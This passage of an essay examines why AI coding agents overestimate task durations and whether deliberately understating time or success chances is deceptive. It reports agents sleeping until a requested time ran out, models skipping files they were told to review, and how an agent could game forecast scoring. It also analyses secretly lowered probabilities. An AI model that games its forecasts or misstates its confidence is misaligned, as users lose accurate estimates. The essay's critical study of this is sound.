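The most popular explanation is that models learned how long work takes from their training data, where nearly all remarks on the subject concern human workers. *coding agents sense of time*, a blog post, calls this "anthropocentric time bias" and gives the example of a coding agent that plans three to four weeks for work it then finishes in eleven minutes.

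Models do give different estimates for themselves and for humans, though. In 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast engine for running Lua programs, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person.

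A model could still start from the human time and adjust it too little. On short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person, while on long tasks the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* also reports the worst overestimates on short tasks, where too little adjustment would cause the most error. But a model that ignored human times and simply avoided very short answers, such as "twenty seconds", would produce the same pattern.

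Another possible cause is that models have no internal clock. To test how much agents rely on outside evidence of time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long 23 finished runs had taken. When Sol could see the whole session, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the transcript had no timestamps or other time cues, such as a test report ending "Finished in 2.34s", Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. So the agents had mostly been relying on time cues in the record.

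The stripped transcripts also lacked the model's reasoning, which makes the result harder to interpret. Reasoning is nearly all the work on a science question, so the model had to judge those runs with most of the work missing. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from these questions. Without them, the typical misses were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

The lack of a clock would explain why a model is unsure how long its work takes, but not why its forecasts are too long more often than too short.

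Completion time also depends on serving speed, which varies with the hardware and how the provider runs the model. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one, by Garikaparthi's figures. Some providers now sell the same model at more than one speed. The prompt doesn't include the speed, so even a model that predicted its token count perfectly couldn't work out the time from that alone.

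If a model predicts that it will use half the tokens it actually uses and take three times as many minutes, it is either assuming that it generates tokens at a sixth of its real speed or not calculating the minutes from the tokens. The second seems more likely, but the evidence on tokens comes from different models and tasks than the evidence on minutes.

None of these experiments separates the causes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention two further possibilities, that models learn typical durations from timestamped logs in their training data or make assumptions about their own generation speed, but say their results can't distinguish between them. Feedback would be a good test, because a model that lacks only a record of its own past times should improve quickly once it has one. In a small test of this by Garikaparthi, GPT-5 overestimated five jobs by an average factor of 13.2, then overestimated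 five new jobs by a factor of 2.3 after learning how far off it had been on one job. With so few jobs, and different ones before and after, the improvement may not be due to the feedback.

### Long estimates and deliberate ones

People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the confident belief that a project will go to plan even though most similar ones ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, but those who finished took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

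Those worst-case dates, which are comparable to underpromises, were only 7 days too early on average, compared with 22 days for the best estimates. Asking for pessimism therefore removed most of the bias, but the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, hardly changed (23.2 days against 22.6). Some students were now far too pessimistic, while others were still too optimistic.

Buehler and colleagues also asked students to think aloud while they made predictions. About 71% of what they mentioned was their plan for the job, and only 7% was past experience. When Fable 5 and Sol explain forecasts about themselves, they too list the steps of the work. If listing steps makes people's estimates too short and models' too long, models probably misjudge how many minutes each step takes.

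In a second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students were giving optimistic dates on purpose, to look good. They told half the participants that the aim was to compare predictions with results. Those participants were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that they believed their own predictions.

AgentTime has no such comparison for models, and measuring how long a task took can't replace one. If a model forecasts fifteen minutes and takes six, the nine-minute gap is the same whether it expected fifteen minutes or expected six and padded its forecast.

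Other results count against padding. Fable 5 and Sol predicted slightly shorter times for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". If they were padding their own forecasts to impress people, their estimates for themselves should be longer, because they would have no reason to pad a forecast about another agent's work. Sol also overrates the quality of its finished work, which would be odd if it were deliberately underpromising on speed. Token forecasts are too low, whereas a general habit of caution should push them up.

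This doesn't rule out unintentional padding learned from training data. Human engineers often add a margin to the dates they give managers, and a model trained on thousands of those dates may treat them as plain forecasts. It would then report its actual prediction of how long the work will take, but that prediction would be too high.

### Making an estimate come true

An agent partly controls how long it works, so it can make its forecast accurate without knowing anything about the task. For example, it could forecast an hour, finish in ten minutes and then wait for the remaining fifty.

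Some agents can already work for close to the amount of time they are given. In AgentTime's largest experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task for the full time requested, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 5.1 only 4%. When given 16 times as long for the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long.

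Models that finished on schedule often didn't use all their time productively. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had finished a practical task on schedule. In 11, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 such runs. For all three models, the longest time allowance improved the score over the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks.

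The user had asked the sleeping agents for a full period of work, so they weren't sleeping to make a forecast look accurate. An agent with nothing left to do can either stop early or wait. Reporting an hour of work after waiting for part of it would be misleading.

If a developer scores a time estimate against the run that follows it, a model can improve its score by adjusting the run to match the estimate. Astra's forecasts miss by a typical factor of 2.9, but when it is asked to run for a set time, it misses by a factor of only 1.18. If Astra treated each forecast as a request, its apparent error could fall to roughly 1.2 without it getting any better at predicting its speed. It would wait when the forecast was too long and hand in unfinished work when the forecast was too short. Since unfinished work lowers the agent's score and waiting does not, an agent scored this way would do best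 to forecast long and fill the time. AgentTime's main test avoids this problem by taking the forecast and the running time from separate sessions.

There is no sign yet that agents adjust how long they work to match their own forecasts. In the preliminary study, the agents had to print a forecast as their first line of output and then start work in the same session, so they could have done so. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and stopped after 17.5.

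A run can also get closer to its estimate by taking longer, even without any waiting. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. According to the paper, this happened because the model thought for longer and so used more of the time it had forecast, not because it had become a better judge of time.

An agent that delays a fix to match its estimate is worse for the engineer than one that only pads the estimate. If an agent promises a fix in fifteen minutes and delivers it in six, she gets it nine minutes early and can see that the estimate was too long. If it holds the finished fix until the fifteen minutes are up, her customers stay locked out for nine extra minutes, and the estimate looks accurate to her.

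## How one belief can give several honest numbers

The question "how long will it take?" has several correct answers, even for an agent that knows its own speed perfectly. In the timing experiments, the researchers treated it as having only one when they compared each agent's single estimate in minutes with the time a run took.

Suppose the agent has fixed ten bugs much like the one in the login service, in 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 25 and 40 minutes. It has no reason to expect the next one to be different, so it bases its estimate on those ten times alone. It could answer 11 minutes, the median, since half the jobs took less than that and half took more. It could answer 14.9 minutes, the mean. It could also answer 25 minutes, the 90% quantile, because nine of the ten jobs finished within that time. Each answer is honest if the agent says which one it is giving. If it just says "25 minutes",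 the engineer can't tell whether to expect the fix then or well before.

The 40-minute job raises the mean above the median. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) says nearly all tasks have a lopsided spread like this one, because no job can take less than zero minutes and there is hardly any limit to how long one can take.

People also give estimates without explaining what the number means. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe asking software developers to estimate a programming task and then asking what they had meant by the number. Of the developers, 37% meant the time needed if nothing went wrong, 27% the most likely time, 9% a cautious figure they were very likely to meet, and 5% the median. The other 22% didn't know. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that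 economic forecasters reduce their beliefs to one number in different ways, usually optimistic ones, and recommend asking for probabilities in surveys instead.

This makes the evidence on agents harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's time forecasts were too high 83% of the time, which would also happen if Sol could predict its own speed well and always gave its 83rd percentile. Other evidence counts against a deliberate margin, but answers to a question that doesn't specify which number to give can't show whether there was one.

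### Choosing one number

Sometimes there is only room for one number, and the best choice then depends on what a mistake costs. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that each way of scoring forecasts has its own best answer. For the ten jobs, the answers are quite far apart:

| How a developer scores the error | Best single answer |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.9 minutes |
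| Absolute error | 11 minutes |
| Error as a share of the actual time | 9 minutes |
| Error as a share of the forecast | 18 minutes |

For absolute error, any forecast from 10 to 12 minutes does equally well. Gneiting cites three business surveys in which roughly half the respondents measured error as a share of the actual figure. This measure favours low forecasts, and a low forecast of how long a task will take is optimistic.

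In Gneiting's simulation, a statistician who knew exactly how a volatile asset price behaved forecast its true mean every day, while a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and a much lower percentage error. When the statistician could tailor her forecasts to the scoring method, nobody beat her on any measure. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either reveal the scoring method in advance or name the number they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

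An engineer plans around forecasts rather than scoring them. Say she puts a notice on the login page telling customers when to come back. If the job runs past that time, customers return to a broken page, and she loses nine units of goodwill for each late minute. If the job finishes early, customers stay away from a working page, and she loses one unit for each early minute.

To find the best time to announce, start low and consider adding one minute. If the job is still running at the announced time *x*, the extra minute saves the cost of a late minute, *L*. If the job has already finished, it adds the cost of an early minute, *E*. Writing *F*(*x*) for the chance that the job finishes by *x*, another minute is worth adding as long as

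(1 − *F*(*x*)) × *L* > *F*(*x*) × *E*

The two sides are equal when *F*(*x*) = *L* / (*L* + *E*), so the best time to announce is the quantile given by the penalty for lateness divided by the sum of both penalties. Here that is 9/10, so she should announce 25 minutes. Because there are only ten past jobs, any time from 25 to 40 minutes gives the same average penalty. If the penalties per minute are equal, the best time to announce is the median.

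| Announced time | Past jobs finished by then | Average cost if late and early minutes cost the same | Average cost if late minutes cost nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 5 of 10 | 6.9 | 50.1 |
| 14.9 minutes | 7 of 10 | 7.7 | 38.3 |
| 25 minutes | 9 of 10 | 13.1 | 25.1 |

Economists know this rule from the newsvendor problem. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) uses the problem to explain why a shop should forecast a quantile of demand rather than the average. A vendor who buys a newspaper for $1, sells it for $3 and can't return it misses out on $2 of profit for each customer turned away and loses $1 on each copy left over. The vendor should therefore stock enough to meet demand on two days in three.

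The case for giving the engineer a number well above the median is respectable, but it depends on how much an error in each direction hurts her, and that can change from one day to the next. Suppose that tomorrow she has to release the fix by hand and wants to know when to come back to her desk. She loses three units for each minute a finished fix waits for her, because customers are still locked out, but only one for each minute she waits for an unfinished fix. The rule now gives 1/4, so she should come back after 8 minutes. Her average loss is then 8.1 units, compared with 36.3 if she comes back after 25 minutes. The agent's belief is the same on both days, but the margin that protected her on the first day now increases her loss.

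Catching a bus is a similar problem, since missing it is usually worse than waiting for it. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes an experiment in which some people saw only a predicted arrival time. Others also saw how likely the bus was to come at different times, such as an 85% chance that it was at least seven minutes away. The second group made better decisions about when to be at the stop.

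If the engineer wants to estimate the total time for several jobs, she needs the mean. Ten jobs like these should take 149 minutes in total. Adding ten medians gives 110 minutes, which is too low, and adding ten 90% quantiles gives 250, which she would almost never need if the jobs are independent. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an IT project with 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. The project still took 3,130 hours, 15% more than the predicted 2,723, because tasks can overrun by far more time than they can save.

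An agent that doesn't know a user's plans can give two estimates instead of choosing one for the user. It could say, "Probably about 11 minutes, and nine in ten jobs like this are done within 25." Many projects already use two estimates, a 50% quantile for the plan and an 85% quantile for the budget.

An agent that gives a wide range may lose some credibility. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen showed software professionals four estimates of the same job, 74% thought the developer who said "between 900 and 1100 work hours" was the most competent. More than half thought the one who said "between 500 and 1500" was the least competent, although that estimate was the most likely to be right. *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England paper on economic forecasts, describes a trade-off in which admitting uncertainty may weaken a forecast's influence at first but may protect the forecaster's credibility later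 by preparing people for mistakes.

### A probability is already the whole forecast

An agent has only one honest number to report for its chance of success. With completion times, a 90% quantile adds information because the median doesn't show how long the slow jobs take. But a 50% chance of success already implies a 50% chance of failure, and there are no other outcomes to describe. An agent that believes 50% and reports 30% is therefore misstating its belief, not summarizing it more cautiously.

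The quantile rule still works for a yes-or-no outcome, but it gives only a yes or a no. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, every quantile is either 1 or 0. Unequal costs therefore affect whether to go ahead, but not the probability. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) connects yes-or-no decisions to decisions about amounts through the ratio between the cost of protecting yourself and the loss you would otherwise suffer. In a yes-or-no decision, that ratio determines how high the probability has to be before you act. When you can choose how much protection to buy, it determines which quantile to plan for.

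Take a colleague of the engineer who has a good set of automatic tests. A successful fix by the agent saves him 60 minutes. A failure costs him only 30, because the tests catch a bad patch quickly. If the chance of success is *p*, handing over the bug pays when

60 × *p* > 30 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above one third. At 50%, he can expect to gain 30 − 15 = 15 minutes. If the agent reports 30% instead, he calculates an expected loss of 3 minutes, fixes the bug himself and gives up the 15.

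The engineer has no such tests. She loses 120 minutes if a patch fails, so her threshold is still two thirds. The 20-point discount does her no harm on the bug with a 50% chance of success, since she would decline it anyway. But it lowers an 80% estimate to 60%, so she declines that bug too and gives up an expected saving of 24 minutes. A discount can't improve the decisions of anyone who already applies the right threshold to an accurate estimate.

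Lowering estimates can help someone who applies the wrong threshold. Suppose the engineer and her colleague both skip the arithmetic and hand the agent any bug with an estimated chance of success above 50%. The engineer then takes on too many bugs. Lowering every estimate by about 17 points would correct that, because a true 67% would appear as 50%. Her colleague takes on too few, and he would be better off with an agent that overclaims by 17 points, so no fixed discount suits them both.

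An agent's doubt about its own estimate is already part of the probability, so it doesn't justify the lower number that people often recommend. If the agent thinks its chance of success is either 40% or 80%, and finds the two equally likely, its overall chance is 60%. The doubt matters if the engineer can reduce it before she decides, for example by letting the agent read the code for five minutes. The agent should tell her beforehand that reading the code could raise or lower the estimate a lot, which she couldn't learn from a report of 45%.

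### Discounts that users can undo

Underpromising does the least damage when the user can work out what the agent really expects. She can do this only if she knows about the discount, it stays the same, and she can reverse it.

If the agent halves every probability and tells her so, she can double them to recover the original estimates. Gneiting gives the general result that rescaling forecasts one-to-one does no harm, because anyone can reverse the rescaling before scoring them. She could also reverse the underpromiser's adjustment in the ten-bug example, because it always subtracted 30 points from its estimates of 80% and 40%. But if some of its estimates had been 5%, 15% and 25%, it would have reported all three as 0%, and she couldn't have told them apart.

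The agent reports a bug with a 25% chance of success as hopeless. Whether that matters again depends on the user's threshold. Neither she nor her colleague would hand over such a bug. But someone who loses only 5 minutes on a failure should hand over anything above about 8%, and handing over this bug would save them an expected 11 minutes.

A varying discount loses information even when its average is known. Suppose the agent subtracts 10 points half the time and 30 points the other half, so a reported 50% can mean either 60% or 80%. The engineer learns from experience that the agent fixes 70% of the bugs it reports at 50%. That is above her threshold, so she hands them all over and gains an average of 6 minutes per bug. If she had the original estimates, she would hand over only the bugs at 80% and gain an average of 12 minutes per bug, counting the ones she kept.

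If the discount is hidden, she has to work it out from results, which is slow. Suppose the agent succeeds on 16 of the first 20 bugs it rated at 50%. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the discount could be anything from 8 to 42 points. She may have to start again when the model is updated. She also sees results only for the bugs she hands over, and a user with her costs has no reason to hand over a bug rated at 50%. The agent's low estimates may therefore keep her from ever finding out that they are too low.

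Even specialists struggle to tell from past forecasts whether a forecaster added a hidden margin. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied 108 professional forecasters of US economic growth, 90 of whom had forecast too little growth on average. By the usual test, close to 30% of the forecasters failed to use their information rationally, when only 5% should fail by chance. That test assumes that forecasting too much and too little are equally bad. When the economists allowed one error to be worse than the other, about 5% failed, and a modest difference between the two was enough to produce this result. So most of these forecasters may have been sensibly cautious. But Elliott and colleagues warn that tests on so few forecasts per person could easily miss irrationality, so they may also have been poor forecasters.

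Some methods estimate the margin directly. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann show in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* how to infer from a series of forecasts how much worse a forecaster considers errors in one direction than in the other. But their method assumes that the forecasts are rational, which is exactly what is in doubt with an AI model. The engineer only needs to know how much to add back, but the developer needs to know whether an estimate was deliberately lowered or sincerely too low, because the two call for different remedies.

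Durations are easier in one respect, because she sees every finishing time (as long as the agent hands over its work when it is done). If nine jobs in ten finish within the stated time, she can infer that the stated times are roughly 90% quantiles. But she can't work out the median for a particular job from that. A stated 25 minutes fits both the ten jobs above and a kind of job that always takes between 20 and 25 minutes, so the agent has to tell her the typical time if she needs it.

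### When both sides add a margin

A hidden margin does more harm if the listener adds one too. Suppose the agent gives 25 minutes for the login bug without explaining that this is a 90% quantile, and the engineer takes it for the typical time. She knows that a safe deadline is about 2.3 times the typical time (25/11 for the ten past jobs), so she tells customers to come back in 57 minutes, though none of those jobs took longer than 40. With her costs of nine and one, this averages about 42 units per job, compared with 25 for a single margin and 50 for the bare median, so the second margin removes most of the benefit of the first. If her manager then applies the same rule to her figure, a job that typically takes 11 minutes gets a deadline of more than two hours.

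Two discounts on a probability can do harm even when either alone would be harmless. The agent estimates a 60% chance of fixing a bug but reports 40%. Her colleague hands over a bug if the chance is above one third, so he would still hand this one over. But he has read that coding agents overrate themselves, so he subtracts another 20 points, which leaves 20%, and he doesn't hand it over. He loses an expected 24 minutes as a result.

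His discount is reasonable, since it would have improved most of the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected. Users who have worked with overconfident models will probably keep discounting for a while after the models improve. A developer whose model has become accurate would do well to tell users that its estimates need no correction, and to publish the record that supports this. Lowering the estimates a little "to be safe" would make them even less accurate for users who have learned to discount them.

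### An assistant that knows the costs

A deliberately low estimate is easiest to justify when the agent knows how much a failure would set the user back and the user won't do the arithmetic. Suppose the engineer has mentioned that she loses two hours when a patch fails, but she is busy and hands over any bug the agent says it has a better than even chance of fixing. The agent believes it has a 60% chance of fixing a new bug. If it says so, she hands the bug over and loses an expected 12 minutes. If it says 43%, she declines and avoids that loss, so the false number leaves her better off.

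People in experiments often fail to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) put participants in charge of a road maintenance company. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze, so salting had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. When the chance was only slightly above that, participants left the roads unsalted 61% of the time. Those who saw the probability made this mistake more often than those who didn't, but they also wasted less salt on nights when salting wasn't worth the cost.

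But the agent can do the arithmetic for her without changing the estimate. It could reply, "I have about a 60% chance of fixing this. I'd suggest doing it yourself, because a failed patch would lose you two hours, so it's only worth my trying if the chance is above 67%." If she follows the advice, she gets the same protection that the false 43% would have given her.

She might not, and the evidence is mixed. In an online test, Grounds compared a plain temperature forecast with one that added the probability of freezing and one that added advice based on the 17% rule. Decision quality didn't differ significantly between the three groups. People trusted the forecast with a probability more than the plain one (3.22 against 2.74 on a five-point scale), and trust in the version with advice fell in between.

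Earlier laboratory experiments that Grounds reviews gave clearer results. Advice alone did not improve decisions over the plain forecast, but advice with a probability did. A conference abstract, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that the combination did no better than the probability alone, so the probability may account for most of the improvement. A probability may also make people more willing to take advice. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied how false alarms affect people's response to such advice and found that people followed it more often when it came with a probability. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, people with a high school education or less benefit from such numbers as much as college graduates do.

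None of these experiments made the comparison that would settle the question, between a secretly lowered probability and an accurate one given with advice. The lowered number might well work better for people who ignore advice. But the agent would still have to lower it by the right amount for each user, and an agent with enough information to do that could also explain its reasons.

The agent may also be wrong about how much time a bad patch would take the engineer, and then the explanation is more useful to her than the protection. If a tester is free this week and can catch a bad patch in half an hour, she can see that the agent's two-hour figure no longer applies. She keeps the 60%, ignores the advice and hands over the bug, for an expected gain of 24 minutes. If the agent had told her only "43%", she would calculate an expected gain of only 9 minutes, and she would turn down the agent's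 help if she stuck to her usual rule.

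## When a deliberately low estimate is deceptive

Suppose an agent believes it has a 60% chance of fixing a bug but tells a busy engineer 43% to keep her from taking a bad risk. Most people would call that a lie, though perhaps a kind one, because the agent believes the number is false. But an assistant can also leave her with the same low expectation without stating a false number, and it is harder to say what to call that or whether it is any better.

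### Lying, misleading and deceiving

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2015), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe is false to someone, intending them to believe it. It is still a lie if the statement happens to be true or the listener isn't fooled. Deception doesn't require a statement, since you can deceive your neighbours by packing a suitcase where they can see you, so that they think you're going away. But it does have to succeed, which means the deceiver must intentionally cause someone to have a false belief.

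In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul defines lying without requiring an intention to deceive. Roughly, people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth, unless they are speaking figuratively or have used the wrong word by mistake. An assistant answering a question about its own chances of success vouches for its answer, unlike an actor delivering lines on stage.

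On Saul's definition, a speaker who only suggests something false is misleading, not lying. In one of Saul's examples, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil, and when she asks about peanuts, he truthfully says he didn't put any in. Nobody thinks better of him for avoiding a lie, and Saul concludes that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them.

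Jonathan Webber disagrees in *Liar!* (2013). He argues that if you catch someone misleading you, you stop trusting what they hint at but can still trust what they actually say, whereas if you catch them lying, you can't trust either. An engineer whose agent misleads her could therefore still get the truth by asking exact questions. That advantage doesn't help the many users who ask once and act on the answer.

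All these definitions require a belief, and the traditional one also requires an intention. For a model, "belief" means its best estimate. A model's intention is harder to define, but the question of underpromising doesn't depend on it. If a company's software takes 30 points off the model's estimate before showing it, the model's report was sincere, but the company misled the customer. If the company instead trains the model to subtract the 30 points itself, the customer is just as misled, and the company still intended it.

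### Four replies from an agent that expects to succeed

Suppose the agent believes it has a 90% chance of fixing the login bug, and the engineer asks how likely it is to succeed.

"About 60%" is a lie on both definitions. "About" leaves room for 57% or perhaps 65%, but not for 90%. The answer is false even if a single attempt has no true probability, because she asked for the agent's estimate and the agent misreported it.

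"At least 60%" is true, because 90 is more than 60. But it misleads her, because listeners expect speakers to give as much relevant information as they have. She will assume the agent would have said "at least 85%" if it could. The philosopher Paul Grice used expectations like this to explain how people communicate more than their words mean. But if she hands over any bug with a chance above 60% and only wants to know whether this one qualifies, "yes, at least 60%" is a complete answer. The agent can also avoid misleading her by adding "and probably a good deal more".

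"I might manage it" is also true, and how much it misleads her depends on how she understands "might". In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists "It might be" among the phrases for a best guess that has a decent likelihood of being wrong. Someone who understands "might" that way will expect failure more often than one time in ten. If the agent said "might" about every task, she would learn almost nothing from the word.

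An agent that says "I commit only to a first draft" tells the user what it undertakes to deliver without giving a probability. This is not a lie, and it isn't misleading in itself. But if the agent says only this when she asks about its chances of success, she will probably conclude that she should expect no more than a draft, and the statement then misleads her in the same way as "at least 60%". If the agent adds "and I think there's a 90% chance of a complete fix", the reply is entirely honest.

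Underpromising depends on the user having a false belief. She is more pleased when the fix arrives because she expected less than the assistant did, so the method fails if she realizes the estimate is deliberately low. An assistant that doesn't mention its chances may also leave her with a false belief, but only as a side effect.

### Degrees of insincerity

An agent that believes it has an 88% chance of success is rounding if it says 85%, but misreporting its estimate if it says 60%. Definitions of deception based only on whether the speaker believes the statement don't work very well for figures between those two.

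Neri Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a Scalar Phenomenon*, treats insincerity as a matter of degree. "I'll fix it" expresses near certainty, "I'll probably fix it" expresses less confidence, and "perhaps I'll fix it" expresses less still. Speakers are sincere when they have roughly the confidence they express, so someone who is nearly sure and says "perhaps" misreports their state of mind, as does someone who has serious doubts and says "certainly". On this view, "I might manage it" is itself insincere when an assistant is nearly sure it will succeed, because a hedge expresses a level of confidence.

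A small understatement can do more harm than a large one. The engineer's threshold for handing over a bug is still two in three. If the agent lowers its estimate from 90% to 70%, she makes the same decision as before, but if it lowers its estimate from 70% to 65%, she keeps a bug she should have handed over.

In *Lying, Risk and Accuracy* (2017), Sam Fox Krauss proposes that a liar must expect that trusting them will make the listener's beliefs less accurate. The traditional definition instead requires liars to believe that what they say is false. Suppose someone tells you flatly that the ice is safe while privately thinking the odds are even. They don't believe the ice is unsafe, so by the traditional definition they haven't lied, yet they have exposed you to a large risk of believing something false.

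The Brier score gives one way to apply this to estimates. If the agent believes the chance is *p* and the engineer comes to believe *q*, the agent should expect her belief to score

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

where lower is better and the second term is the part that nobody can remove without knowing more about the bug. With *p* at 90%, an engineer who believes "about 60%" has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

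Whether that leaves her worse off depends on what she thought before. If she had guessed 50%, her expected score was 0.25, and the false number improved it. If she had guessed 80% from the agent's record, her expected score was 0.10, and the false number made it worse. By Krauss's requirement, the same sentence can therefore be a lie to an engineer who had guessed 80% but not to one who had guessed 50%.

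That verdict on the agent seems wrong, because in both cases someone asked for its estimate and it gave one it didn't believe. The true number would have given either engineer a score of 0.09, half of 0.18. Matthew Benton objected more generally in *Lying, Accuracy and Credence* (2018) that Krauss's account fails to separate lies from cases of telling the truth. The accuracy test is probably more useful for measuring the damage a statement does than for deciding whether it was a lie. It shows that a false low number can leave a very pessimistic user better informed than silence would.

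### Forecasts and commitments

The engineer can hold the agent to a commitment but not to a forecast. If the agent says it has a 90% chance of success and then fails, it has done nothing wrong, because a 90% chance means failing about one time in ten. If it promises a fix by noon and doesn't deliver, it has broken its word, even if the chance of success was 99%.

People can have a good reason to commit to less than they expect. A shop that expects a parcel to arrive on Tuesday may guarantee only Thursday, because it has to refund the postage if the parcel is late. If the shop tells the customer both days, the customer knows what it expects and what it guarantees. But if the customer asks "When do you think it will come?" and the shop says only "Thursday", it has given its guarantee instead of its forecast, and the customer will stay in on the wrong day.

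People also commit to more than the evidence supports, as Berislav Marušić discusses in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013). A couple exchanging vows know that many marriages end in divorce, and a smoker who promises to quit knows that many people relapse. They seem to be ignoring the evidence if they believe they will succeed, and insincere if they don't.

Marušić answers that keeping these promises is up to the people who make them. When something is up to you, you settle whether you will do it by deciding, based on your reasons for doing it, and you don't have to go by how often people like you have failed. Your friends, who can't make the decision for you, may reasonably go by the statistics.

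An agent can only forecast whether it will find a bug's cause, because it doesn't fully control that. It has more control over whether it runs all the tests, leaves the customer database alone and lists whatever it skipped, so it can reasonably commit to those while giving an uncertain forecast for the fix.

Even then, the engineer is in the friend's position and should look at the record. The models that the Tara Research Team tested often skipped files they had been told to review, so a model that commits to reading every file may be promising against the evidence. Marušić's answer assumes that whoever makes a decision can carry it out. The skipped files are a reason to doubt that about the model, so his answer fits the model less well than it fits the smoker.

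A commitment from an AI assistant is also worth little unless someone backs it. The company could refund the cost of failed runs, or its software could stop the agent from handing over code that fails the tests. Without such backing, the engineer can't hold anyone to "I commit only to a first draft." She would be right to treat the statement as a forecast, and it is far too low.

### Defending the low number

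Padding is so common in some trades that it may not fool anybody. If a builder and a client both understand "six weeks" to mean "six weeks at most", a builder who expects to need four has said something true. Thomas Carson has defended some bluffing in business negotiations on similar grounds. He argues that a false statement about one's lowest acceptable price may not be a lie when experienced negotiators all know that nobody vouches for such statements.

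But both sides have to know the convention, and there is no sign of one for AI estimates. Even the software developers in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's survey didn't share one. A general-purpose assistant also talks to people from every trade, including many who have never hired a builder. So the defence works where users know the margin, for instance because the assistant states it. But they can then correct for it, so the assistant is no longer underpromising in any way that matters.

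A different defence is that a low estimate can be for the listener's own good. People tell white lies out of kindness, and an assistant may know that a particular user takes disappointment badly or will misuse an accurate number. The busy engineer would save time if the agent said 43% instead of 60%, and she might thank it later.

She might also be furious, and the agent can find out by asking her. If she says, "Give me cautious numbers, I hate being let down", a low estimate follows her instructions and doesn't deceive her, though it would still be better to tell her roughly how cautious the numbers are. Without her agreement, the agent is guessing how a wrong estimate would affect her, what her habits are and how she would react. A company that builds low estimates into its product makes the same guess for every customer at once. The company also has a stake in the guess, because satisfied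 customers give it better ratings.

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok proposes judging a lie by a test of publicity, which is whether it could be justified openly to reasonable people, including those it might deceive. Suppose a company announced that its assistant understates its chances of success by 30 points to make customers happier. Some customers might accept the reason, but all of them would add the 30 points back. The policy works only while customers don't know about it, so it is hard to claim that they would agree to it.

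Humility is a better reason for a low number. An agent may look at a bug, find nothing that should stop it and arrive at 90%, while knowing that models often miss what goes wrong. It would be foolish to ignore this. But an agent that takes it seriously no longer believes 90%. Suppose it gives itself a 90% chance if it has understood the bug report correctly and a 10% chance if it hasn't, and suppose it misreads one report in five. Its overall chance is then

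0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and "about 74%" is its honest answer. The defence is correct here, but what it defends is an accurate estimate. It gives no support for going on down to 60%, since the agent has already counted the misreadings. Nor does humility always mean a lower number. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, so a humble Opus 5 that knew its record on such tasks would raise its estimates.

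The remaining defence of low estimates is that they do less harm than high ones. If an agent says 90% when the chance of success is 60%, an engineer may ship a broken patch to her customers, whereas she usually just loses some time if it says 60% when the chance is 90%. So if an estimate has to be wrong, it should be too low, at least where failures are dangerous.

I think the comparison is often right, but it doesn't justify an error that the agent could avoid by saying what it believes. An agent that is worried about broken patches can say "90%, but please test this before you release it". Understating can also do more harm than wasting time. If someone who can't afford a lawyer asks an assistant whether it can draft an appeal against an eviction, and the assistant believes it can probably do it well but says "I might manage something", that person may not appeal.

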